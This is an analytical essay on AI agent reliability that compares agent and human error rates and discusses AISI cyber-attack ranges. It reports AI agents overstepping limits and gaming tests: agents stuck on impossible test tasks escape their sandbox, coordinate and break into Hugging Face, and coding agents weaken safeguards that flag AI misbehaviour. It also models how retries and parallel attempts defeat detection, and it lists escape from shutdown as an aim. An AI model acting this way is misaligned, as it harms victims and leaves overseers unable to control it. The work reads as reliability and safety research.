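All the rates so far are averages over many tasks, and an average leaves out much of what someone needs to know before leaving an agent alone. Arvind Narayanan leads a group at Princeton University that studies this problem. In his keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he warned that the public tends to read rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs. The group's paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. It divides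 reliability into four dimensions:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task.
- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when conditions change slightly, for example when someone rewords the instructions or a tool returns an error.
- **Predictability** is whether we can tell in advance, perhaps from the agent's own stated confidence, when it is likely to fail.
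- **Safety** is how much harm its failures do.

Every-time success, the chance that all of several attempts succeed, is one way to measure consistency. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of preparing a daily report correctly, and each day is independent. Its chance of getting all five reports right in a working week is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

Over 20 working days, the chance of making no mistakes falls to about 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of a week without a mistake, the agent would need to succeed on each report 95.6 percent of the time. It already has a 99.97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the same five days, so it would look almost perfect in a demonstration that kept only the best of five attempts.

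The 33 percent figure assumes that the runs are independent. If the agent always succeeded on 80 percent of tasks and always failed on the rest, it would succeed in all five runs on 80 percent of tasks. GPT-5's results near its METR horizon partly followed this pattern, so we can't tell from an average alone which figure to expect.

Predictability can matter as much as the success rate. An agent that fails 20 percent of the time but flags nine in ten of its failures leaves unflagged errors in only 2 percent of tasks. If it raises few false alarms, a person can check about a fifth of its work and leave the rest. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but never flags a failure leaves unflagged errors in 10 percent of tasks, so its user has to check everything.

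Success rates are also a poor measure of safety, since a late report and a deleted database each count as one failure. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Such a failure can make later ones harder to notice, but it would barely change the average success rate over thousands of tasks.

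## People on the same tasks: human error rates and self-correction

An agent's success rate of 50 or 80 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often a skilled person would succeed at the same work. METR has some data on this, because it paid people to do its tasks so it could time them, and they often failed.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's paper on time horizons, reports more than 800 attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95 percent) at single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds. On longer tasks, they succeeded in 286 attempts, out of 558 according to the main text (51 percent) or about 460 according to an appendix (62 percent), so the success rate depends on which attempts are included.

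Most of the people who did the longer tasks had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's advertisement for the job, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour. Testers could use the internet but not language models, and could spend up to eight hours on a task. On a task that took testers four hours on average, those who succeeded earned a $200 bonus, and the fastest of them earned another $400.

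METR fitted the same kind of curve to the human results as it uses for agents. The table compares this curve with those for two models from 2025.

| Task length | METR's testers | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 78% | 90% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 39% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 26% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% | 33% |

On this curve the testers' 50 percent horizon is about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues expected it to be closer to eight hours, because they were willing to pay people to work that long, and they think the measured value is artificially low.

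### Why METR's figures are a poor guide to human reliability

METR wanted to know how long tasks take, so it designed the payments to produce quick successes. Testers who doubted they would finish could often earn more by guessing, or by giving up and starting another task. Other testers lacked the expertise for a particular task or stopped for no clear reason. At least one person, often a METR employee, had completed each task, so none was impossible.

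METR bases a task's length only on successful attempts, which makes people look even less reliable. Suppose four people attempt a task. One finishes in two hours and the other three give up after five. METR records a two-hour task with a 25 percent success rate. If the other three had finished in eight hours each, the geometric mean would have made it a task of 5 hours 40 minutes with a 100 percent success rate. The rule also shortens agents' horizons, and Kwa and colleagues expect the largest bias on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the testers succeeded.

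METR's David Rein said in *47*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI risk (2026), that making good use of failed attempts would take more people per task. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number at about four, and say that 29 percent of tasks in METR's later suite use an expert's value instead of human times. If two of four people succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent.

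Some of METR's other choices made the testers look more reliable than they were. METR wrote 71 of the very short tasks and dropped those that more than one tester had failed. On some of the remaining tasks, people could keep trying until they got the answer right. On a set of eight-hour research tasks, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so roughly half of them would pass however good they were. They could also use AI tools.

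The people and the agents don't face the same test either. METR leaves out failed human attempts partly because people give up for reasons that don't apply to models, but agents give up too. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in 16 the agent had abandoned the task early or submitted an answer without checking it. Agents may also have an advantage. Witkin argues that models' training data contains solutions to around a third of the tasks in METR's main suite.

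Human results depend a lot on which people we choose. METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than its testers. Familiarity with the project matters even more. In a small test on METR's own code, outside testers took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One problem took a maintainer 20 minutes and a tester 113 minutes, and METR would have had to change the tester's fix before using it.

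Success rates in other human tests are similar to METR's, though the tasks differ. *Think Fast* (2026), which also takes its human times only from correct attempts, reports 495 successes in 733 attempts, or 67.5 percent. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), which tests the use of business software, people succeeded on 97.9 percent of simple tasks and 61.2 percent of complex ones. Some of the complex tasks had more than 150 steps, and a single mistake could void the run. If every complex task had 150 steps and slips caused all the failures, people would have made an uncorrected error in about one step in 300.

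The people tested had never used the programs before and had to type their answers by hand in a strict data format, so their results don't support *UI-CUBE*'s claim that 61.2 percent is a realistic ceiling for current AI systems. An experienced clerk would presumably do better, and so might an agent.

### The task length at which AI stops beating people

Instead of fixing a success rate, as METR's horizons do, one proposal looks for the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's testers, which is the length where the two curves cross. If $a$ is the log odds of success on a one-minute task, $\beta$ is the slope, and the subscript $h$ marks the human curve, the crossing point $t^*$ satisfies

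$$\log_2 t^* = \frac{a - a_h}{\beta - \beta_h}.$$

GPT-5 is more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones, as the table shows.

The argument for this measure is that people also succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR's human curve falls to about 3 percent for tasks lasting a month, so an AI that completed half of such tasks would be far better than METR's testers. Up to late 2025, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual 50 percent horizon doubled every seven months.

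The crossing point was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it jumped to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, when METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's human curve, people would complete about four in a million tasks of that length, so being more reliable than people there is meaningless.

The jump occurs because Claude Opus 4.5's curve is almost as flat as the human one, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Claude's log odds on a one-minute task are about 0.77 higher than people's.

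| Difference between the slopes | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 13 hours |
| 0.04 | 14 months |
| 0.02 | about 740,000 years |

METR cannot measure slopes nearly this precisely. The result is just as sensitive to the quality of the human data. If people could complete 50 percent of 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, Claude Opus 4.5's crossing point would fall to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. The proposal warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally and calls for better human data.

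A more serious problem is that an AI can raise its score by failing easy tasks. These failures flatten the fitted curve, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.6, and a flatter curve moves the crossing point further out. The 1.9-month doubling time excludes Claude Opus 4.5 but relies on the same unstable ratio, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI is approaching human reliability.

It still makes sense to compare AI with people, but it would be safer to compare their success rates only at lengths where both have attempted enough tasks, without extending either curve. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than METR's testers at all of those lengths, but the testers had a reason to hurry. A fairer test would pay people only for correct results, and tell both people and agents to keep checking until they were confident.

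### Error rates in human reliability analysis

Engineers have estimated human error rates for decades, mainly to assess the safety of nuclear power stations. The best-known method is THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983). An analyst splits a job into single actions, looks up a nominal error rate for each, and adjusts that rate for conditions such as stress. In 1986, J. C. Williams introduced HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which is quicker to use because it gives rates for broad types of task.

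The last column of the table shows how many times a person could do each task before the chance of having made no errors falls to one half, according to the serial success formula.

| Method | Action or task | Nominal error rate | Even-odds point |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | Omitting a step of a short written procedure, with boxes to tick | 0.1% | 693 |
| THERP | Misreading an analogue meter | 0.3% | 231 |
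| THERP | Omitting a step of a long written procedure, with no boxes to tick | 1% | 69 |
| HEART | Completely familiar routine task, with time to correct errors | 0.04% | 1,733 |
| HEART | Routine, well-practised task done quickly | 2% | 34 |
| HEART | Complex task needing a high level of understanding and skill | 16% | 4 |
| HEART | Totally unfamiliar task done at speed | 55% | less than 1 |

HEART's highest rate here is more than a thousand times its lowest, so no single human error rate can be compared with an agent's. HEART and THERP also use steps of different sizes. A "complex task" in HEART may contain dozens of the actions that THERP counts separately.

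HEART then multiplies the nominal rate when conditions are bad. The maximum multipliers are 17 for an unfamiliar and rarely met situation, 11 for too little time to detect and correct errors, 8 for having no obvious way to reverse a mistaken action, and 3 for little or no independent checking. Someone doing a completely familiar task makes a mistake about once in 2,500 attempts. If they cannot undo a mistake and nobody checks the result, the rate can rise to $0.0004 \times 8 \times 3$, or about one in 100. Several of these conditions also describe an AI agent working unsupervised, though nobody has shown that the same multipliers apply to AI.

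These numbers are rough. They come from plant records, simulator studies and expert judgment, and many describe control rooms of the 1970s and 1980s. In a 1997 validation study by Barry Kirwan and colleagues, 30 assessors used THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. Estimates this accurate are useful for finding the weakest part of a procedure, but if the error rate per step is off by a factor of ten, so is the number of steps a person can be expected to complete before making an error.

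### How many errors people notice and repair

The nominal rates don't measure how many errors remain, because people catch many of their own. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason reported that people detected about 86 percent of slips in routine actions, 73 percent of errors in applying a familiar rule, and 71 percent of errors in working out something new.

A slip is easier to notice than a mistaken plan because the result differs from what the person intended. Someone who means to press "save" and presses "delete" can see that something is wrong. But a person who has misunderstood the problem may carry out the wrong plan perfectly, and each step will look as they expected. The detection rates in Reason's comparison come from a few small studies, mostly of set tasks, so they are better evidence of this pattern than of the rates to expect in a particular job.

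**Data entry** errors depend heavily on how people check their work. In *Preventing Human Error* (2011), Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace had 195 students type in data from 30 sheets. One group typed everything once, another also compared their entries with the sheets by eye, and a third typed everything twice while software pointed out differences. Those who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed the data twice, and did not do significantly better than those who didn't check at all. As with language models, an external check helped far more than rereading the work.

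**In medicine**, a second person often does the checking. Jennifer Cina and colleagues (2006) observed a hospital pharmacy where technicians filled 140,755 doses, and 3.6 percent of the doses contained an error. Pharmacists caught 79 percent of these errors, which left 0.75 percent of doses wrong. Without any change in the technicians' error rate, this check raised the chance that a batch of 100 doses would be free of errors from about 3 percent to 47 percent.

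**In aviation**, two pilots watch the instruments and each other. Matthew Thomas and colleagues (2004) studied observers' records of ordinary airline flights and found that crews still detected only about half of their errors. Most of the undetected errors had no serious consequences, so a system that tolerates mistakes can have a very good safety record even when people miss many of them.

### Why people can err constantly and still work for years

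A common objection to the compounding argument is that people make mistakes every day and keep their jobs for decades, so the error rate per step can't determine whether someone can work for a long time.

Suppose an employee makes 1,000 small decisions a day and gets 0.1 percent of them wrong. That is one error a day, or about 10,000 over a 40-year career. The employee has almost no chance of an error-free career under the serial success formula, but no employer asks for one. The employee does have to avoid an error bad enough to end the career, and has at least an even chance of doing so for 40 years if no more than about one error in 14,400 is that serious.

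So the objection shows that the raw error rate isn't decisive for people, because they or others repair nearly all of their errors, or the errors do little harm. It doesn't show that the same is true of agents. An agent with the employee's error rate would last as long only if its errors were as rarely fatal. Jobs have also changed over many years to suit the mistakes people make. Shops accept returns, and banks can reverse some payments. People tend to add checklists and second signatures to work in which one slip could kill somebody.

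A common reply is that people owe this record to colleagues, procedures and institutions, so we should compare an isolated agent with an isolated person. Some evidence from medicine supports this. In a study of two Boston hospitals, David Bates and colleagues (1995) found that staff intercepted 48 percent of harmful or potentially harmful medication errors made when a doctor ordered the drug, but none of those made when somebody gave it to the patient. Pharmacists and nurses handle an order before the drug reaches the patient, but there is usually nobody left to catch a mistake made in giving it.

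But people working alone still correct many of their own errors. To see how self-correction combines with checking by colleagues, suppose a worker errs at 1 percent of steps and corrects 80 percent of those errors, roughly the share in Reason's comparison, and that colleagues then catch 79 percent of the rest, as the pharmacists did.

| Who repairs errors | Lasting error rate | Even-odds point |
|---|---|---|
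| Nobody | 1% | 69 steps |
| The worker alone | 0.2% | 346 steps |
| The worker and colleagues | 0.042% | 1,650 steps |

In this example, the worker's own corrections and those of colleagues each move the even-odds point about five times further out. The table is only an illustration because its figures come from different fields, but it suggests that the reply is about half right. People are much less reliable without the organisation, but not as unreliable as their raw error rate implies. The agents that Duan and colleagues followed recovered without help from about half of their errors, which is below the detection rates in Reason's comparison. But noticing an error is easier than recovering from it, and the tasks were different, so the true gap between agents and people could be smaller.

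METR's testers worked alone on unfamiliar projects, so they are close to the isolated person in the reply. Their low success rates would seem to favour the agents, except that the bonuses rewarded giving up. "Isolated" should mean without other people but with tools, since a programmer working alone still has a compiler and tests, as does a coding agent.

The right comparison depends on the question. A company deciding whether to replace an employee with an agent should compare how they perform inside the company, where colleagues would check both. An agent acting against its operators' wishes couldn't ask those colleagues for help, so a person working alone is the better comparison, unless the agent can recruit copies of itself.

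Copies may be poor colleagues, though. THERP includes a correction for people who are likely to make the same mistake. If a checker misses an error with probability $N$ on average, and a second checker is highly dependent on the first, the chance that the second misses what the first has missed is

$$\frac{1 + N}{2}.$$

THERP's nominal probability that a checker misses an error during a routine check against written instructions is $N = 0.1$. Two independent checkers would both miss 1 percent of errors, but two highly dependent ones would both miss 5.5 percent, because the second would catch only 45 percent of the errors that got past the first. Copies of one model have the same training and may be at least this dependent, but we can't estimate their dependence from human error data.

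Organisations catch mistakes, limit how much one person can spend, keep records from which somebody else can restart the work, and replace people who fail. A business's survival for 50 years is therefore evidence about the organisation rather than about any one employee's reliability, since most of its jobs may have changed hands several times.

To compare people and agents properly, we would need to measure errors and repairs separately. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends that evaluations of self-correction record both the errors a system repairs and the correct answers it makes wrong. Researchers could get both counts by extending Zhao's planted-error test to people. People and agents would start from the same half-finished project, containing the same errors. Each would work first alone and then with a reviewer.

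## A simulated network attack: when a few successes in ten attempts are enough

An employer needs an agent to succeed nearly every time, but an attacker who uses one to break into networks may need only one success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how often agents succeed at this kind of attack.

### Results on "The Last Ones"

AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, works alone and can process up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

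In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table's last column gives the range of true success rates that fit each result, at 95 percent confidence.

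| Model | Completed attacks | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

With only ten attempts, luck can change a score a lot. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had given GPT-5.5's result as 2 out of 10, so one extra success raised its measured rate by half. The two versions of Mythos Preview may also differ less than their scores suggest. If both had a true success rate of 45 percent, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes systems that control industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack on this network in 3 of 10 attempts, while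 the April version never did.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

The April version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32, so the seven failures averaged about 18. If all the steps had been equally hard, a 30 percent success rate would imply 96.3 percent accuracy per step, and the failed attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average. Seven failures are too few to be sure, but this suggests that the early steps were easy for the model and that it got stuck on a few hard ones later.

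AISI warned that the network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

### A harder network that two models always solved

In December 2026 AISI published results for a more secure network, "Zero Energy". Its designers planted no route to the goal, unlike those of "The Last Ones", who built in weaknesses. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve "Zero Energy".

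AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models solved Zero Energy every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated equipment problem cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done well on the easier network, failed every time.

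Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of a high success rate under these conditions, but the true rate could still be as low as 78 percent. The conditions also favoured the models in several ways, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms.
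- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach at the start.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

### At-least-once success

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

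An agent that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding in all five. The same agent could therefore be far too unreliable for daily work and still be good enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 | In 10 | In 100 | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
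|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | over 99.9% | practically certain | 4 |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | practically certain | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% | 299 |

The 83 percent figure is uncertain because it is based on only ten runs. If Mythos Preview's true success rate were 7 percent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be only about 30 percent, and if the rate were 65 percent, that chance would be more than 99 percent. A model that fails all ten runs may still not be harmless. With a true success rate of 10 percent, it would have a 35 percent chance of failing all ten, but it would probably succeed at least once in 29 attempts.

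Attempts are cheap compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Five attempts with Opus 4.6 cost $425, which would buy 357 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Over that many attempts, a success rate of 0.5 percent would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

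AISI's results don't show that DeepSeek V4-Pro has even that success rate. On average, it made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that never finished the attack. If it always gets stuck at the same step, 357 attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one.

**Errors compound as an attack gets longer, so a few retries are no longer enough.** At 96.3 percent accuracy per step, an agent would finish a 64-step attack 9 percent of the time and a 128-step attack 0.8 percent of the time. It would need an average of about 3 attempts per success for 32 steps, 11 for 64 and 123 for 128.

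The agent needs far fewer tries if a new attempt can start where an earlier one stopped. Suppose the 128-step attack has eight stages of 16 steps, and the agent never has to repeat a finished stage. It has a 55 percent chance of completing a stage, so it needs an average of about 1.8 tries per stage, or about 15 short tries in total instead of 123 tries at the whole attack. Saved versions of the code give a programming agent the same advantage.

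There is some evidence that agents can build on earlier progress in this way. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, saw one model save time and money by using what a different model had already achieved. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* therefore warns that a system may be easier to attack again if its owners have only partly repaired it. If they undo everything the attacker achieved, the next attempt has to start from the beginning.

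### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. But failures are often correlated, and in that case a failure is evidence that the agent can't do the task at all.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, roughly the pattern METR found for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon. Its average success rate is 50 percent. With three tries at a task, its chance of at least one success is

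$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\left(1-0.5^3\right) = 62.5\%.$$

If the agent had a 50 percent chance of success on each try at every task, the figure would have been 87.5 percent. More tries cannot raise the agent's chance of success above 67 percent, because it cannot do a third of the tasks.

| Number of tries | At least one success, every task a coin flip | At least one success, mixed tasks | Chance that the next try works if all these failed (mixed tasks) |
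|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 10% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% | 0.05% |

The first try is by far the most valuable. After one failure, the agent's chance of succeeding at the same task drops from 50 to 17 percent, because the task is now twice as likely to be impossible as to be one the agent completes half the time.

Many of AISI's results are even closer to all or nothing. AISI also uses shorter, self-contained security tasks, six of which would take an expert more than eight hours. It reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a token limit. On "Zero Energy", the two Astra models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Retries would have made little difference to any of these models, but the results did change with a larger token budget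 for GPT-5.5 and a newer model on "Zero Energy".

"The Last Ones" seems to fall in between, since the same model sometimes finished it and sometimes didn't. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such records don't show whether a model lacks the skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. Another try will probably end at the same place if the model lacks the skill, but it might well succeed if the model lost track of its plan.

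Correlated failure makes the owner of a network that an agent can't break into fairly safe from retries, but it gives less protection to network owners as a group, because an attacker who doesn't care which network they get into can look for an easier one. In the example above, three tries at three different tasks, chosen at random, give an 87.5 percent chance of at least one success. Moving to another network helps much less if every network has the same defence and the agent can't get past it.

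### How detection limits retries

So far, failed attempts have had no consequences. Now suppose that after each failure there is a probability $d$ that defenders notice and stop the attacker for good. Let $S$ be the chance that the attacker succeeds before that happens. The attacker either succeeds at once, with probability $p$, or fails without being stopped, with probability $(1-p)(1-d)$, and is then back at the start. So

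$$S = p + (1-p)(1-d)S,$$

which gives

$$S = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

With $d = 0.5$, the attacker succeeds first 46 percent of the time when $p = 0.3$, but only 2 percent of the time when $p = 0.01$.

| Success rate per attempt | $d = 0$ | $d = 1\%$ | $d = 10\%$ | $d = 50\%$ | $d = 100\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

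In terms of odds, the formula simplifies: the odds of succeeding before being stopped are the odds of success on a single attempt divided by $d$. If half of failures lead defenders to stop the attacker, unlimited retries only double the single-attempt odds. If 1 percent do, retries multiply them by 100. An unreliable agent is therefore dangerous mainly where its failures go unnoticed.

The formula also assumes that the attacker makes one attempt at a time and that defenders respond before the next one begins. But many agents can work in parallel, as in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at once, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and all of them finish before anyone responds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent instead of 2 percent.

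Defenders can also stop an attempt that was going to succeed. On "Zero Energy", GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders had a 5 percent chance each hour of noticing the agent and shutting it out. The agent would have to get through every hour undetected, so its chance of success would shrink with each hour, as it does with each step for an agent whose run can be ended by a single error.

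| Run on "Zero Energy" | Duration | Chance of finishing undetected at 5% per hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5 h 18 min | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 h | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 h | 11% |

An agent that always succeeds in an undefended network could therefore usually fail in a defended one. The table also shows why speed matters. AISI, quoted by Mathur, says a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection. In Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says attacks like these would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

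### Which harms allow cheap retries

An agent with a low success rate can still cause harm if one success is enough and failed attempts take little effort and are hard to notice. It needs a much higher success rate if a failure can expose the attacker, or if the harm depends on the attacker staying undetected afterwards.

| Aim | Cost of a failed attempt | Value of retries |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive one person among thousands with a false message | Usually an ignored message | High |
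| Get into any one of thousands of poorly monitored systems | A little computing time | High |
| Get into one particular, well-monitored network | A risk of discovery each time | Low unless the agent is already fairly reliable |
| Escape from a developer that would shut the agent down | Possibly the end of the operation | Low |
| Stay hidden in a network for months | Discovery, which ends the operation | None |

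The reliability an operation needs can change from one stage to the next. Getting into a network may take only one success in many attempts, but staying there requires avoiding discovery every day. An intruder with a 2 percent chance of being discovered each day has a 16 percent chance of lasting 90 days, however many attempts it took to get in.

Defenders, by contrast, need a safeguard to work every time, just as the agent running Anthropic's shop had to hold firm with its customers every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused to do one of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

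The NCSC's account of recent attacks supports the argument that attacks can do harm without being very reliable. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, some of which interrupted services or gave attackers a foothold. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC said these attacks exploited old weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is what we would expect if many of them succeeded through repeated attempts. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, Tom Lovell of the security company Infinity Group also stresses how quickly and cheaply attackers can now look for openings. However, people directed these attacks, so they are weaker evidence about agents acting alone.

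AISI and the NCSC also give the main reasons for caution. AISI notes that developers monitor their models and that an attacker would first need a way into the network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh says the "Zero Energy" results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the newest models could probably break into some British organisations without help.

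These positions are compatible because organisations differ so much in how likely they are to notice a failed attack. By the formula, an agent with a 10 percent success rate gets in 92 percent of the time if the target notices 1 percent of failures, and 18 percent of the time if it notices half.

AISI's published results give good estimates of $p$ for a few simulated networks but none of $d$, because nobody was defending those networks. RAND argues that tests should include active defenders, and AISI said in April that it planned to add real-time incident response. Such tests would be most useful if they recorded how often the agent got in, how often defenders noticed failed attempts, and how long defenders took to respond.

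## The Hugging Face incident: many fallible agents at once

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, with no access to the internet or to one another. Many of them crashed, repeated each other's work or acted on a false assumption. Yet the investigators think the agents got further together than one similar agent would have, even in a very long run.

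OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hugging Face, the victim, gave its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

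### From impossible tasks to a break-in

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. A successful attack reveals a secret string, or "flag", which the agent submits as proof. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. About 95 percent of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

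Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score, and found that they could leave messages in a service that supplied them all with software.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note asking others for help |
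| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a message board used by agents, but they let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service fail; OpenAI finds that they have taken control of it and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents in the new test reach the internet and start another message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and shares them |
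| 11 July | Agents read internal files at Hugging Face, then run their own commands there |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

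Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They ran code in 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

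### One success at each stage was enough

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its account, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The total includes exploration as well as attempts to break in. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account, said the agent was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

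Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues give the number of agents that failed or stalled, so we can't calculate a success rate per agent. We have only partial signs of how unreliable they were. Of the 5,855 files the investigators identified on the message board, 23 percent were incomplete or corrupted. In one large project, agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones. They built the replacements, but the investigators never saw them get the test to load one.

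The break-in succeeded anyway because different agents could complete different stages. One agent found the credentials and later a way to read Hugging Face's files. Another was the first to run commands there. Each shared what it had found, so hundreds of others could start from that point. An attacker in the simulated network could similarly save time by building on an earlier attempt.

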